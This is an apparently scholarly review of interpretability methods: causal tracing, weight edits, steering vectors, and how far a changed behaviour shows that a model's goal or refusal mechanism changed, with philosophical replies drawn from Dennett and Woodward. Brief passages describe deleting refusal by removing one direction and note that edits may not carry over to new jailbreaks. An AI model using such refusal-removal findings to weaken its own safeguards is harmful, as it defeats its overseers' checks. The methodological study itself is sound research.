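The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing. A researcher disturbs the model's input until it can no longer give the right answer, then restores the original activations at one layer to see if the answer returns. ROME edits MLP weights in the middle layers, a choice justified by causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits often worked in layers where tracing didn't place the fact. The paper also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one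 of these, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

This is less strange given that every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 points to the score for "baseball" when the prompt mentions Honus Wagner, and no other layer contributes. Tracing will correctly point to layer 5. But if a researcher edits layer 8 to add 6 points to "football" for the same prompt, the model will answer "football", even though layer 5 still adds its 4 points to "baseball".

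*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) asks the reverse question, whether a successful edit is evidence of where a model stored information. In the example, the successful edit at layer 8 would be poor evidence that the model had originally stored Wagner's sport there.

Reblitz-Richardson later drew the same distinction for refusal. Deleting refusal by removing one direction shows how easy it is to remove, but not what information determines whether the model refuses. To investigate what does, he patched larger and larger parts of the model's moral representations between 42 pairs of matched requests. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing as he patched more, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside these moral representations. He ran this causal test only on OLMo-3,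 and Llama seemed to draw on broader moral content when it refused.

Intervening on a direction can also work poorly even when the direction represents the intended concept. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study, steered a finished model using harmfulness directions from different stages of its training. Directions from late in pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text, had the expected effect, but it was modest. Directions from any later stage worked much better.

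## The inference from changed behaviour to a changed goal

Someone who edits a network, sees it behave differently and concludes that its goal has changed is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. The edit changed the model's behaviour.
2. The edit was an intervention on one variable in the model.
3. That variable plays the role of a goal.
4. No rival variable explains the change in behaviour.
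5. So the edit changed the model's goal.

Steps 2 and 3 entail the conclusion, because if the edit changed some variable, and that variable is the goal, then the edit changed the goal. But nobody observes directly that either step is true. The researcher observes the new behaviour and accepts both steps because they seem to explain it better than anything else would. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how thoroughly other explanations have been sought.

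### What each step assumes

The claim that the edit changed behaviour assumes that the behaviour changed in the intended way, and that an arbitrary edit of the same size wouldn't have done just as well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a case where these assumptions failed. A representation associated with the agent's actions was easy to decode from its activations. Skipping one attention or MLP block changed the agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases, but not towards any particular action. Steering towards a chosen action produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering along a random direction of the same length.

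Treating the edit as an intervention on one variable assumes that it doesn't affect the behaviour by some other route, and the edit's success doesn't establish this. Shih and colleagues steered their state-tracking model towards a chosen next state and got it in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% they achieved by editing the model's encoding of the state directly. Yet at most 13% of the steering vector, measured by squared length, lay in the subspace they had edited directly. On the past-tense task, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the right one when scaled to the same length, so success there is poor evidence that the edit acted on any particular variable.

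For a variable to act as a goal, later computation has to combine it with beliefs about the situation. If the edit merely favours certain outputs, the argument fails at this step. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new assignment, while part of the steering's effect still followed the old one. The equivalent test for a grid agent would swap the controls for left and right. An agent that knew about the swap and had a new goal would use the other control, but an edit that just favoured "left" would now send it the wrong way.

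A researcher can claim that no rival variable explains the change only after thinking of the serious rivals and running tests that could tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Hypotheses that no available test can separate form what statisticians call an equivalence class. If "it wants coins" and "it mistakes coins for keys" are still in the same class after all the tests, the researcher isn't entitled to choose between them.

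Even if one of these steps fails, the goal may still have changed. For example, the old and new goals might lead to the same action in every test, so that the edit changes the goal without changing the behaviour.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence about networks using Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests:

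| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: certain activations predict refusal | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
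| Counterfactual: on one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other prompts |

Counterfactuals are usually the hardest causal claims to establish, but those about a neural network's activations are easy because the researcher can repeat the run with the activations edited.

It is much harder to say whether the model would have refused if given the goal of preventing harm. There may be many ways to give it that goal, and the answer could depend on whether the model still fails to notice that the request is harmful. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual has no definite answer until we specify what stays fixed. For a goal, this requires a causal model with separate variables for the goal and the beliefs, which is what the researcher hoped to discover.

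Stronger evidence of these kinds also does not identify the variable by itself. Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that reliably produces refusals a "control handle". Before claiming that the model has a refusal variable, they would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompt and does not affect other concepts, and ideally that edits to it combine properly with the rest of the computation.

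They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that readers could take about half of the claims to be stronger than the evidence supported. A typical claim used the word "encodes" to describe a patching result. The count depends on how they ranked such verbs, and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

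### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu make a related complaint with the slogan "validation is not identification". A researcher validates an explanation by checking that experiments turn out as it predicts. To identify a cause, the researcher also needs a reason to think that other explanations would have predicted something else.

Suppose an edited agent now goes west, where the coin is. One hypothesis is that it wants the coin, and another is that it wants the key but thinks the key is in the west. Each predicts that the agent will go west 95% of the time. If it does so in 950 of 1,000 runs, the result fits both hypotheses closely but leaves the odds between them unchanged, because each run multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.95 or 0.05/0.05. If the coin and the key are then swapped, and the first hypothesis gives a 95% chance of going east while the second gives 5%, a single run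 in which the agent goes east multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 19.

The scores researchers usually report can have the same weakness as those 1,000 runs. According to Lin and Liu, a large effect from patching doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and an ablation that has no effect may have missed some of the units involved.

#### The audit

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on network internals to see whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have proved it false. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part.

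Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Two people then coded another 30 papers and again recorded no section dedicated to assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue, so they would have missed such a section even if a paper had one. The coders also gave the same verdict on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled such disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification.

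Lin and Liu accept most of these limits and say that their proposal doesn't depend on the counts. They want papers to follow a norm that economists already have for causal claims:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is somewhat wrong, or a finding that would count against it.
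5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

A paper on the coin-fetching agent might state the assumption that the edit did not change the agent's map of the grid. It could test this by comparing the decoded map before and after the edit, and add that if the map had changed, the results would support only the claim that the edit redirects the agent. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could easily become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests are real. This seems worth the effort, since readers would want to question the assumption about the map.

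### What certification adds

A well-designed test can still mislead if the researcher runs too few cases, or keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee offers a statistical remedy. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. The quantity to estimate is then

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input drawn at random from the declared inputs, I is an intervention drawn at random from the declared interventions, Y is a score between 0 and 1, and E means the average. After each test, the method gives a range for θ. At the usual setting, there is at least a 95% chance that *every* one of these ranges contains the true value, so the researcher can look at the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

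A study needs to state which interventions it used, because its results can depend heavily on them and mean little without that information. Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, swapping in some activations from another image and checking whether the two networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, the best version agreed only 69% of the time, and none reached the 90% threshold.

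Asiaee says that the method improves estimates but doesn't identify causes. For the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, he tested five circuits with between 3 and 13 attention heads, and all five were certified to recover at least 95% of the behaviour on average. The certificates are sound, but they don't show which of the five is the model's mechanism. Similarly, a researcher could certify that an edited agent fetches the coin in at least 95% of a declared set of grids without knowing whether getting the coin is its goal.

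### An edit that fails somewhere new

Many people will think the argument sets too high a standard. One way to judge their replies is to apply them to an edit that passes every test and then fails in a new situation. Suppose an agent used to fetch keys, and after an edit it fetches the coin in all 300 small grids it is tested in. The tests included swapped objects, blocked routes and penalties. In a much larger grid, however, the agent fetches the key.

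#### The pragmatist: reliable control is enough

A pragmatist doesn't care whether the edit changed the goal, as long as the agent reliably does what its users want. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar attitude to research as a whole. The company's interpretability team gave up on ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and began to measure progress by results on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems the team ultimately cares about.

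For someone who will only use the agent in small grids, this is a good answer. If the edit failed in 1% of such grids, it would pass 300 independent tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so the failure rate is probably below 1%. But this calculation assumes that future grids resemble the tested ones, so it puts no limit on the failure rate in large grids.

To judge beforehand whether a large grid is similar enough, the pragmatist needs some idea of how the edit works. Joshi and colleagues make this point about proxy tasks, where success is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, add that nobody can test a network on every possible input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone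 when the apple had a label with the word "phone" stuck on it. They say that ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have predicted this error, but that it made sense once researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names.

Searching for a good edit can make the inference from changed behaviour to a changed goal even less reliable. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Google DeepMind's approach, warns that the harder researchers optimize for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from what they care about. Someone who tried 500 edits in small grids and kept the best-scoring one might well have picked an edit that works only because the grids are small.

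The pragmatist therefore doesn't need a claim about goals, but still needs a reason to expect the edit to keep working. There is no such reason if the agent's old goal is intact and the edit only interferes with it in small grids.

#### The interpretationist: goals are patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists object that a goal need not be a separate variable inside the network. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them, which he calls taking the intentional stance. This criterion doesn't make everything an agent. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay there, so attributing a desire gives us no new predictions.

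On this view, the patterns are real even though they may be invisible at a lower level. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's finger as he places an order. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The claim that the brain contains states that correspond neatly to each belief is a separate one, and less certain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies this view to language models and suggests that an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary.

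A common objection is that desires of this kind don't seem to cause anything. Eronen replies that they can be causes in Woodward's sense. He compares them to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure over the ocean that affects the climate. Its relation to the movements of individual particles is too complex to work out, but scientists can detect it in several independent ways. Eronen thinks we are justified in treating beliefs and desires as real causes if they let us predict much behaviour, can be detected by independent methods, and meet interventionism's conditions.

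If this is right, an edit to thousands of weights could change a model's goal even though no single variable inside the model encodes it. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument would then be too strict. But searching for rivals would matter just as much, because false beliefs also produce patterns in behaviour. Since Eronen keeps Woodward's conditions, he would still have to show that the edit didn't affect behaviour by changing a belief instead.

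An interpretationist could explain the failure in the large grid by saying that the agent wants coins but can't recognize them from far away, or that it has wanted keys all along and the edit interferes only when the grid is small. Dennett doesn't expect any interpretation to work perfectly, so one odd result needn't overturn the view that the agent wants coins. But if the agent fetches the key in every large grid, even after a close look at both objects, that view becomes hard to defend. Dennett also thinks that in some cases, such as self-deception, there is no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants. A half-successful edit might produce another such case.

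So the 300 successes were not enough for an interpretationist to be sure that the goal had changed, because attributing a goal also means predicting what the agent will do in untried situations. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that we can insist on interpretations that hold up in new situations, but that building one requires further assumptions about how the system works inside. Language models make this harder because an apparent goal may last no longer than the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a change of context can easily alter a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

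#### The moderate: claim less

A moderate keeps the claim about goals but limits it to a stated range of situations, as Woodward does with claims about invariance. The moderate might say that in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares with one key and one coin, the edit made the agent pursue the coin, whatever the route and wherever the objects were. The failure in the large grid doesn't contradict this claim, but a failure in a 12 by 12 grid would.

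I think this is the best of the three replies, but it needs two safeguards. The researcher has to state the range before seeing where the edit fails, because a claim that is narrowed after each failure can never be refuted. The range also has to be wide enough to justify the word "goal", since an agent that pursues the coin in only one grid, by one route, may just have a habit.

Researchers can sometimes extend the range without testing every new situation. Joshi and colleagues recommend Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another. The conditions depend on which mechanisms differ between the two settings. If a larger grid only means a longer walk, the effect of the edit should carry over. If the agent also encodes distant targets in a part of the network that the edit didn't change,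 it may well go back to fetching keys. Anyone who wants to use the agent in large grids would have to find out which is true, or test the agent there.
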